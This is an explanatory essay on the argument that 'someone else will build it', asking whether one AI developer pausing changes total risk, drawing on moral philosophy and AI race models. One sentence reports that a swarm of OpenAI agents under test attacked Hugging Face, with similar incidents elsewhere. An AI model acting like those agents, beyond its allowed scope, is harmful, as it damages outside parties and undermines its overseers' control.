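# "Someone Else Will Build It": What One AI Developer's Restraint Changes

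## What the argument claims and what would have to be true

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Some of their scientists think these models could lead to disaster. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People who hold such views and keep building AI usually argue that someone else would build the same systems anyway, so stopping would change little or make things worse.

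Governments reason in the same way. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026. At the same event, he said that if China pulled away on AI, even the large American defence budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made a more careful case about companies. It described a joint pause, in which several well-funded laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions and check on one another. One laboratory could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this "accomplishes much less" because it would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation the company wanted. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less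 safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A commentator at the legal site Lawfare made the stronger claim that a single laboratory's pause "would accomplish little". The two claims differ because a pause can accomplish much less than a joint one and still be worth doing.

The view is also common among staff. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international way of slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories thought competition was too intense for any one laboratory to slow down by itself.

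All of these are claims about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if an actor does something and what would have happened if it had not. They depend on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if one actor did not. They also suit the people who make them, so their premises deserve checking, though the claims may still be sound. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before it published its June report, and cited an industry analyst who wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

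### Three versions with different premises

The simplest version of the argument is that others would build the same thing just as soon. For that to be true, rivals would need the chips, staff, money and knowledge to do the withdrawn work. They would also have to want to do it, and to finish at about the same time as the departing developer would have. The replacement share is the fraction of the withdrawn work that others do instead. Climate economists call this leakage, as when other countries burn some of the fuel that one country gives up. The claim is true only if the replacement share is close to 100%.

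In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace wrote that people too easily assume someone else will build what one developer doesn't. She suspected that they treat any pressure above zero as if it had no limit. One of her counterexamples is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing people in huge numbers. AI has far more money and attention behind it than the mould had, so the case shows only that demand does not guarantee a prompt replacement. Even a replacement share of 100% would show only that stopping is pointless, not that it does harm.

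One version of the argument is that others would build AI less safely. For this to hold, the replacements must be worse than the developer that leaves, by enough to outweigh whatever its departure removes. Speakers tend to mix two meanings of "worse". A rival may have weaker safeguards, the measures a developer takes against misuse, theft and loss of control of its models. Or a rival may be just as careful but want the technology for bad ends. Anthropic's warning about "the least cautious actors" is mainly about safeguards. Bessent was talking about rivals' aims when he told a House committee in September that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was too when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI "places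 AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Evidence that Chinese laboratories test their models well would answer the worry about safeguards but not the worry about aims.

The remaining version is that a developer that steps back loses its influence over rivals, research and law. Amodei (2026) gave the fullest form of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, under the name "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its reputation attracts staff whom competitors then try to win back by copying its practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then take more interest in it almost every time. He argues that Anthropic thereby makes the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

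This argument holds only if rivals copy the practices, the practices reduce the danger, and the influence depends on staying at the frontier. Amodei offers his own testimony that rivals copy the practices, but no outside measurement. He also concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pressed the second point, arguing that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example also induces others to race.

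The versions are harder to combine than the people who use them suppose. If rivals will do exactly the same whatever Anthropic does, Anthropic seems unable to influence them much. It could be that the pace of the field is fixed but Anthropic can still influence its safety practices, but that is a further claim and needs its own evidence.

### Four effects of stepping back

To compare these claims it helps to split the effect of one developer's withdrawal into parts:

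change in total risk = hazard added by rivals who take up the work − hazard of the developer's own systems − risk avoided through delay ± effect of changes in how rivals and governments behave

The phrase "someone else will build it" tends to hide the fact that a developer's own hazard disappears if it leaves completely. That hazard exists even at companies that advertise their caution. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, running in a test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Amodei wrote that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A partial pause removes only part of this hazard. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) described one such pause, in which Anthropic, by its own account, postponed the first large training stage of its next flagship model from November to January but continued smaller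 research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the original date and the delay.

How much hazard rivals add when a developer leaves depends on the replacement share and on how carefully they do the extra work. Only work that they take on or speed up because of the departure counts. A rival that would have trained its model anyway adds no new hazard. Governments can hold the replacement share down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* listed Amodei's proposals for doing so, which include limits on sales of advanced chips to China and action against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

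Distillation also bears on delay. On the day Bessent said that China would not pause, three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of data that models process, from American models. This is a form of fast-following, which means keeping close behind a leader by copying its methods, data or model outputs at lower cost. The more followers depend on copying, the more they slow down when there is less to copy, which counts against the claim that someone else will build it "just as soon". If they do not depend on copying and continue at the same speed, the delay is at most the leader's lead over the next developer, so a company in third place may delay nothing by stopping.

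People also disagree about how much the extra time would help. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He still supports an American pause because he thinks it would buy some time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

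That last reason belongs to the fourth part, changes in behaviour, where the disagreement is widest. Rivals may speed up to fill the gap, or relax because a competitor has gone. Governments may ignore a company's pause or treat it as a warning. Even the relationship that Bessent described as a race leaves room for some cooperation. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his remarks of 10 November that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. Both steps are reciprocal, though neither slows either country down.

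In a unilateral pause, a developer or country stops some AI work without a promise that others will stop. A conditional pause begins or ends depending on what others do. Anthropic's June offer was conditional. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a mixed form, in which a company stops alone, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. Irving's plan would test the claim that rivals will not respond, which Anthropic's offer cannot do because it takes effect only after they have.

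### A worked example

In an invented example with three developers, a careful one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and each of its two rivals has a 3% chance. The chances are independent, so the probability that none of them causes one is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.9315, and the total risk is about 6.85%.

| Invented case | Careful developer | Each rival | Total risk |
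|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 1% | 3% | 6.85% |
| Careful one leaves, rivals do not change | none | 3% | 5.91% |
| Careful one leaves, rivals become riskier | none | 3.5% | 6.88% |
| Careful one leaves, rivals become safer | none | 2.5% | 4.94% |

If the careful developer leaves and nothing else changes, total risk falls by a little under one percentage point, even though the two reckless companies build it anyway. But a careful developer adds little risk of its own, so a small reaction from its rivals can cancel the benefit. The benefit disappears if each rival's risk rises from 3% to about 3.49%, an increase of roughly a sixth.

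A reckless developer's exit would reduce the total more. If one of the 3% companies left instead, the total would fall to 3.97%. "Others would be worse" is therefore a good argument only for a company that really is safer than its replacements, and companies are poor judges of that. The example also assumes that the companies' failures are independent. If the careful developer failed only when a rival failed too, say because all three used the same flawed method, the total would be 5.91% with or without it.

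Suppose instead that only the first developer to reach some threshold of capability matters, because its system settles what all later ones can do. If the careful developer is certain to get there first, the risk is 1% if it stays and 3% if it leaves, because a rival then arrives first. More generally, its leaving raises the risk by two percentage points multiplied by the chance that it would have been first. With three equally placed developers, the risk rises from 2.33% to 3%.

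### Risks that add up and risks set by whoever is first

A developer that leaves the race lowers the risk if each developer adds to it, and raises the risk if only the first to build the technology matters. Much of the disagreement over pausing is about which of these assumptions is true, although the two sides rarely say so.

The risks of theft, misuse and accidents mostly add up across developers. A criminal can use a stolen model whether its maker ranked first or fourth, and the incidents of 2026 happened at more than one company. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might run anyway. Each extra runner adds to the strain on the ice. She also doubted that there is a prize for coming first, since the AI may be the winner of the race.

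Bessent takes the opposite view, that if China pulls ahead, nothing else matters. For that to be true, the leader's advantage must be decisive and lasting, so that no later arrival can undo it. Anthropic comes close to this view when it warns that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 attributed a strategy of this kind to the company, in which it races to the most capable AI that it can control and then uses the lead for alignment research. CA23 objected that the lead may be less than a month.

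Amodei's position draws on both pictures. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so his argument about companies does not depend on being first, but his argument about countries does, since he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He also says well-directed AI systems will be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. If so, risks still add up, but a careful developer's departure removes some protection against its rivals, and the risk in the example could rise from 3% to 3.5% without any rival changing its conduct.

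Bessent's claim is about countries and doesn't directly apply to one company's decision. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued, the new leader might well be another American company. Someone who fears Chinese leadership above all would then have to show that losing one American developer shortens the American lead, which is harder than showing that China would gain if the whole country stopped.

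## Moral philosophy: does being replaceable excuse taking part?

Whether a developer may do dangerous work because someone else would do it anyway is a moral question, separate from the factual question of how much a developer's exit changes the total risk. Philosophers have argued about the moral question since the 1970s, usually with weapons research as their example.

### A weapons job that someone else will take

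Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the problem in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family lives on his wife's wages, which strains them all. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George refuses because he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. He is helping George partly because this other man alarms him.

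Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes, and utilitarians are consequentialists who measure outcomes by people's well-being. Williams thought utilitarians must tell George to take the job and find the answer obvious. He doubted the answer and also objected to how easily they reach it. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams called this negative responsibility, and thought it left no room for the ordinary belief that people are especially responsible for their own acts, as opposed to other people's.

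In his other example, an army captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot. He offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a passing botanist, shoots the other one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams accepted that the deaths would in some sense be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but he denied that Jim would be making them happen. Pedro and the captain have their own intentions, and Jim's refusal only gives them an opportunity to act on them. If the captain told Jim that his refusal left no alternative, the captain would be lying. A company that says a competitor's new model left it no choice but to race is making the same excuse.

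Williams thought George would lose his integrity, the connection between what he does and what he believes in. If George must drop his opposition to these weapons whenever a more zealous rival turns up, other people's plans determine what he does with his life. Williams didn't think integrity always takes priority. As the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) pointed out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim.

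Consequentialists can reply that their theory can account for George's reluctance, because taking the job would make him miserable and set a bad example. Williams expected this reply and argued that if taking the job really is best, George's guilt is a mistake, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little weight. A bad example matters only if the act is public and the person has some standing, and George has little. But a frontier developer's decisions are public and its rivals watch them, so its example can matter. Williams added that people go wrong in following a good example only when their own situation differs in a relevant way. If one company builds because it really is safer than its replacements, less careful companies could easily use the same justification even though their situation is different.

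MacAskill argues that taking such a job doesn't always violate a person's integrity, since some people have no deep objection to the work and others object because they are mistaken about its effects. He cites Friedrich Engels, a communist who worked at the textile firm his father co-owned, a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. It's a good example, but Engels was raising money for something he believed in, whereas George would be improving weapons that he thinks nobody should develop. MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George. Many people at frontier developers aren't in George's position either, because they want powerful AI to exist and worry about how fast it arrives. A researcher who thinks nobody should build it, but builds it because others will, is much closer to George's position.

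Jonathan Glover was less sympathetic to Williams. His essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's rule that lies may come into the world, but a brave person should not let them come through him. Under this rule, George should stay out of weapons work even if the weapons get worse as a result. Glover thought this put too much value on keeping one's own hands clean when other people suffer for it. He argued that we can admire the character of people who follow the rule and still think they sometimes decide wrongly.

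Glover also objected that the rule depends on a moral difference between doing harm and letting it happen. This objection counts more against Solzhenitsyn than against Williams, who had said that the distinction tends to break down in very difficult cases. Williams relied instead on whose projects a person is carrying out.

### Where the excuse fails if only outcomes count

Glover thought consequentialists could sometimes reject the excuse. If they always had to accept it, almost anything would be defensible, since somebody will always take a job as a hit man or a gas chamber guard. He distinguished the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none.

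Saving one person from famine is worth just as much when millions of others are starving, even though it can seem to make little difference to so big a problem. Small harms also add up. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers still go hungry, although no bandit has done any of them a noticeable harm. Glover concluded that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. He called this the principle of divisibility. It applies to harms that come in degrees and not to elections, where a vote that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins. The principle therefore fits risks of theft and misuse that grow with each extra developer, but it fits less well a race that only the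 first developer can win.

Someone who says "If I don't do it, someone else will" is claiming to make no difference at all. Glover thought that two popular replies to this claim fail. One is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a full description of the act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If everyone in that position accepts, the result is the same as if one person does. Ignoring what others will do can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms alone without considering what its enemies will do. In the 2026 dispute over pausing, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, nevertheless appealed to rules everyone could follow.

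The other reply is that it's unfair to leave the work to others. Glover answered that if one man stops pushing a car, the rest must push harder, but nobody finds voting harder because a neighbour stays at home. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), reasonably respond that people who care about fairness think shirking is wrong even when it burdens nobody. This objection matters most if some developers do pause, since a company that carries on would benefit from their restraint without sharing the burden.

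Glover answered that people who use the excuse usually count too few effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can do useful work that the rival might not have done. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him will think better of such work. If he refuses on principle, he improves the moral climate a little and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly, and thought the daily lying would be hard to confine to one part of his life. Small effects can also grow through what Glover called spirals, as when a few people sell a currency and others then lose confidence and sell too. Nobody knows how many sellers it takes to start a run, so a sensible consequentialist considers each time that his own sale might help start one.

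These effects don't always defeat the excuse. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family, no influence and hardly any chance of other work, and thought such a person might be right to accept the job. He said people should accept the excuse where the side effects really are too small, but added that it is sometimes better not to say so in print. A later version of the course, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), explains the worry that people would use bad arguments of this form to justify terrible behaviour. Researchers have since run laboratory experiments on how people use the excuse. Companies and governments now use it in public about AI, although they are much better known and more influential than Glover's scientist.

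### Harms that several people cause together

Replaceability can seem to excuse everyone at once. In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on "moral mathematics", Derek Parfit argued that in such cases it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. In his simplest example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway.

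Parfit dealt with this using a more complicated case. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within a few minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly.

1. Y doesn't make the man worse off, since he was about to die anyway, and in more pain.
2. X doesn't make him worse off either, since Y would have killed him whatever X did.
3. If harming someone means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, neither X nor Y has harmed him. Yet the man is dead.
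4. If both had acted differently, he would have lived. So X and Y harm him together, and Parfit concluded that each acts wrongly because of it.
5. The man would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently. To keep Astaire out of it, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

In his next version, X still poisons the man, but Y kills him only because he is already dying and the act that kills him will save someone else's life. Without the poison, Y would not have killed him. The smallest group is now X alone, and Y does the right thing.

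Frontier developers who would each build dangerous AI whatever the others did are like X and Y in the first story. A company that says it joined the race only to make it safer is claiming to be Y in the changed story. To believe the company, one would have to think both that it would have stayed out if nobody else had been building and that its taking part protects people.

Parfit's approach gives less support for stopping alone than one might expect. He held that members of a group ought to do what would be best if they all did it, if each believes enough others will join in. A developer that is sure its rivals won't stop doesn't meet that condition. But Parfit also thought that someone who did the best he could on his own may still have acted wrongly if he could have persuaded the group to do something better. This supports working hard for a joint pause, and only offering to join one may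 not be enough.

Parfit himself was the most important critic of this part of his argument. In the draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences. Frank Jackson defended the practice that Parfit had first called a mistake, and Ben Eggleston published a refutation of Jackson in 2000. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) continued the debate. Consequentialists therefore can't simply take joint harm for granted, but people who think that individuals share responsibility for what their group does have other reasons to keep the idea.

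Parfit also wrote that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and the same reasoning applies when a developer would almost certainly be replaced. Suppose that a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that if its developer stopped, there is a 99% chance that someone else would do it just as dangerously. Stopping would lower the risk by only one in 10,000, but with about eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths. This result depends heavily on the invented numbers, though. If the replacement's project had a 1.02% chance of killing everyone, stopping would slightly raise the risk.

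### What the replacement does instead

MacAskill made replaceability central to choosing a career. In his example, a graduate named Sophie could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next candidate would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more. She might do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away most of her salary, because the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have given away much less.

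MacAskill extended this argument to work that many people think is wrong, such as engineering for an oil company. If Sophie refuses the job, another engineer who probably cares less about the climate will take it. As long as she causes no more emissions than he would have, nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill thought that even the people harmed by climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

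This argument is probably the best moral defence of a careful AI developer, with safety research in place of the donations. It works only if the developer takes a place that someone else would otherwise fill. An oil company hires one engineer for one post, but investors can always fund another AI company, so a careful newcomer may add to the number of developers without displacing any.

MacAskill's example of Oskar Schindler is hard to apply for another reason. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and he ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have. A developer trying to build the best model in the world isn't doing that. MacAskill also excluded jobs such as hit man or concentration camp guard, and where someone does at least as much harm as the replacement would have, he required the good to be much larger than the harm.

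The person Sophie displaces can take a job elsewhere and displace someone else. MacAskill left such complications aside in a footnote, but Benjamin Todd had already examined them in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), where he called the chain of replacements the Iteration Effect. Suppose that the candidate Sophie beats goes to a second charity and saves eight lives a week there, where the person he displaces would have saved six. With Sophie, the two charities save eighteen lives a week; without her, they save fifteen. So her contribution is three lives a week rather than one, without counting what the third person does next.

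The same reasoning weakens the older chemist's advice to George. If George takes the job, his zealous rival can look for another, quite possibly at another weapons laboratory. Keeping him out of one laboratory is worth less than stopping his work. Likewise, if an AI developer outbids a careless rival for staff or customers and the rival finds others, the gain in safety is smaller than it seems.

80,000 Hours, MacAskill and Todd's careers organisation, later became more cautious about the argument. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it said that concluding from replaceability that a job has little impact requires a much more detailed analysis, of the kind it had done for doctors. It also thought that people who fit a job well are probably not very replaceable.

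A post on an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog criticised MacAskill's argument by focusing on harm. It described how people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but feel less blame for harm when others share the blame. It also quoted a writer called Allen, who said he had spent more than three decades on Wall Street. Allen reckoned that everyone in the mortgage securitisation business would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm they had caused. Allen adds up the harm of the whole industry, while MacAskill looks at one person at a time, so Allen's estimate doesn't refute MacAskill's argument. Both could be right, because an industry could do enormous damage even if each person in it made hardly any difference.

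### Changing the outcome and being responsible for a part in it

People who say that someone else would have done it are usually claiming both that the outcome would have been the same and that they are therefore not to blame. Parfit's two gunmen show why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Neither gunman changes whether the man dies, yet hardly anyone would call them innocent. Conversely, Jim's refusal changes how many prisoners die, but Pedro is the one who kills them.

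Whether a developer that would almost certainly be replaced may carry on depends on which view is right. For Glover and MacAskill, the answer depends on the outcome. The developer may carry on, and may even be right to, if its replacement would do at least as much harm, after counting the developer's influence on other companies, any spirals it might start, and what its rivals would do with the staff and money it leaves behind. But the developer needs evidence for all this, since being replaceable is not enough.

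On the view Parfit set out in 1984, if developers would all build regardless of what the others do, they act wrongly together, even if none of them could have changed the outcome alone. Each should try to get the group to stop. A company can avoid this charge only if it is building in response to the others and its work makes people safer.

On Williams's view, a developer is especially responsible for the systems it builds, and its rivals for theirs. He would count near-certain replacement as a reason to carry on, but not a decisive one. Given his view of Jim's case, he wouldn't treat integrity as decisive either. His argument also suits people better than companies, because it is about how a person's work relates to their beliefs. It offers a defence of a researcher who resigns from a frontier developer knowing that someone else will have the job within a month, but much less guidance on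 what the company's board should do.

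## Race models: what happens when one competitor drops out or slows down

For Glover and MacAskill, whether a replaceable developer may carry on depends on what its rivals would do without it. Nobody can test this by removing a company from the AI industry, but researchers have studied the question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Such a model can show which facts the answer depends on, though it can't predict what OpenAI would do if Anthropic closed. Several recent models lead to opposite answers because their builders start from different assumptions.

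### How a lead pays for safety

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report that appeared in a journal in 2016.

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, that falls at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses its safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety costs speed, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
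3. Only the winner's AI matters. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. Write Δ for the leader's lead over the runner-up in capability, and s for the safety the leader chooses. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it expects s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI succeeds multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. If it cuts its own safety to just under s − Δ, it wins, and expects almost s − Δ. Accepting defeat is at least as good when

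s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. Otherwise it takes safety of Δ/e, because with any more it would lose the race, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for safety. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead.

### What happens when the leader quits

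The effect of a withdrawal is easy to calculate from the formula. The table gives examples for two invented sets of three teams, with an enmity of 1.

| Capabilities | Who leaves | Lead of the top remaining team | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | nobody | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | the leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | the runner-up | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | nobody | 0.1 | 90% |
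| 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | the leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | the runner-up | 0.7 | 30% |

The leader's exit raises the risk in the first set and more than halves it in the second. The effect depends on the gap between the runner-up and the third team. If that gap is larger than the leader's lead over the runner-up, the leader's exit makes the race safer. The runner-up's exit always lowers the risk because it lengthens the leader's lead, and the third team's exit changes nothing.

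All the teams in this model want the same things, and the leader is more careful only because its lead allows it to be. When a company says its rivals are less careful than it is, the difference may come from its position in the race. If it left, the next leader would become as careful as its own lead allowed.

Because capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, the average gap between the first and second teams is the same as between the second and third. With three teams, and both µ and the enmity at 1, the average risk is 75%. It stays at 75% if the leader leaves and falls to 50% if the runner-up leaves. So someone who doesn't know the gaps should expect a leader's exit to make no difference to the risk in this model. This gives some support to the claim that stopping is pointless, but none to the claim that it does harm.

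A leader that stays in the race can still raise the risk by slowing down slightly too much. It already slows down by using its lead to be safer, which is roughly the strategy that CA23 attributed to Anthropic. In the first set, a leader that insisted on safety of 0.35 would score 0.65. The runner-up would then need safety just below 0.05 to win, and it would take that chance because, at an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing to it. The risk would be about 95%, which is worse than if the leader had left.

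### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are public and µ and enmity both equal 1, their formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the risks are 50%, 67% and 80%. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and if capability matters much more than cutting corners, a large field is less likely to have a weak winner.

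They also found that the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to cut safety. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other parameters. At an enmity of 1, knowing everyone's is more dangerous, because two teams that can see they are close will both cut safety. When enmity is low and capability matters little, knowing everyone's can be safer.

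Political scientists have applied the same trade-off between safety and performance to states. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied the effect of decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their model, public information is less risky than private information, except when the race is highly decisive. That exception fits with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the race is as decisive as possible because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also noted that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so raise the risk. An exaggerated belief that others are about to build something can therefore be dangerous.

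Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when a state that is behind will use a technology before anyone knows how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up with the leader. This finding doesn't cover highly hostile competitors. If the leader slows down, the laggard could catch up sooner and so stop holding back sooner. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied compute prices and safety subsidies, which governments can influence without asking any company to stop.

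In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed. By the same reasoning, if one firm leaves and the others inherit its chips and staff, the industry should put less into speed. This depends on the pool being fixed. They also found a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

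### Whether rivals follow

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. Whether restraint spreads depends on what each rival gains by responding to it.

In some models the answer follows from how the payoffs are set up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while the other races therefore loses security, however dangerous the AI itself is, because the formula leaves that danger out. People who already think, like Bessent, that only who is ahead matters will find the argument persuasive.

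Firms may keep racing even when they take the danger into account. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game for two developers, each of which is either always safe or always unsafe. If the risk from unsafe development is below about 52%, both choose to be unsafe. Above about 92%, both choose to be safe. In between, each does best by making the same choice as the other. At a risk of 70%, for example, a developer facing an unsafe rival expects 5.4 points if it is safe and 20.4 if it is unsafe. If its rival is safe, it expects 59 points if it is safe and 36.5 if it is unsafe.

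In that game, only the unsafe developer loses points in a disaster. If both developers lost everything, the risk would reduce by the same proportion the 5.4 points and the 68 points that an unsafe pair stood to share, and being the only safe developer would never be the better choice, however high the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how this can lead to a "suicide region", where each side races to deploy a technology even though it expects to lose by doing so. A higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger. The result rests mainly on the assumptions that everyone shares the catastrophe and that leading is better than following. A side that expects its rival to deploy anyway protects itself very little by waiting.

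Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which also models a disaster that ruins everyone. Two firms each choose how fast to advance at every moment. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any time. The less advanced firm adds no risk. So a leader that slows down makes itself safer, at least until the other firm catches up.

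The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh express this danger as an "effective hazard", which is roughly an average of the danger along the path of a race.

- If the hazard is low, racing is stable and the firms can't sustain a slower pace.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable, and both firms prefer the slowdown. But one firm can't bring it about just by slowing down.
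- If it is high, a leader gains by slowing for a while even when its rival never does, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

In one of their intermediate examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't slow down, and resumes racing. It ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. This is close to Irving's proposal that a company should stop alone and resume if nobody follows. On these invented numbers, such a trial would be worthwhile if there were even a modest chance that the rival would join in.

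Cooperation is harder when firms can see each other's models only after a delay, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. When the hazard is intermediate, a joint slowdown lasts only if the delay is short enough. The model assumes that safety improves at the same rate whichever firm stops, which leaves out something Amodei cares about. If a departing company had been doing much of the world's safety research, its exit would be worse than Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

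*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes states as choosing whether to race or pause on the way to superintelligence. The better choice depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled system would cause and the uncertainty of the technology. Because that harm can exceed the gain from winning, a state may have selfish reasons to pause.

### What the remaining firms do

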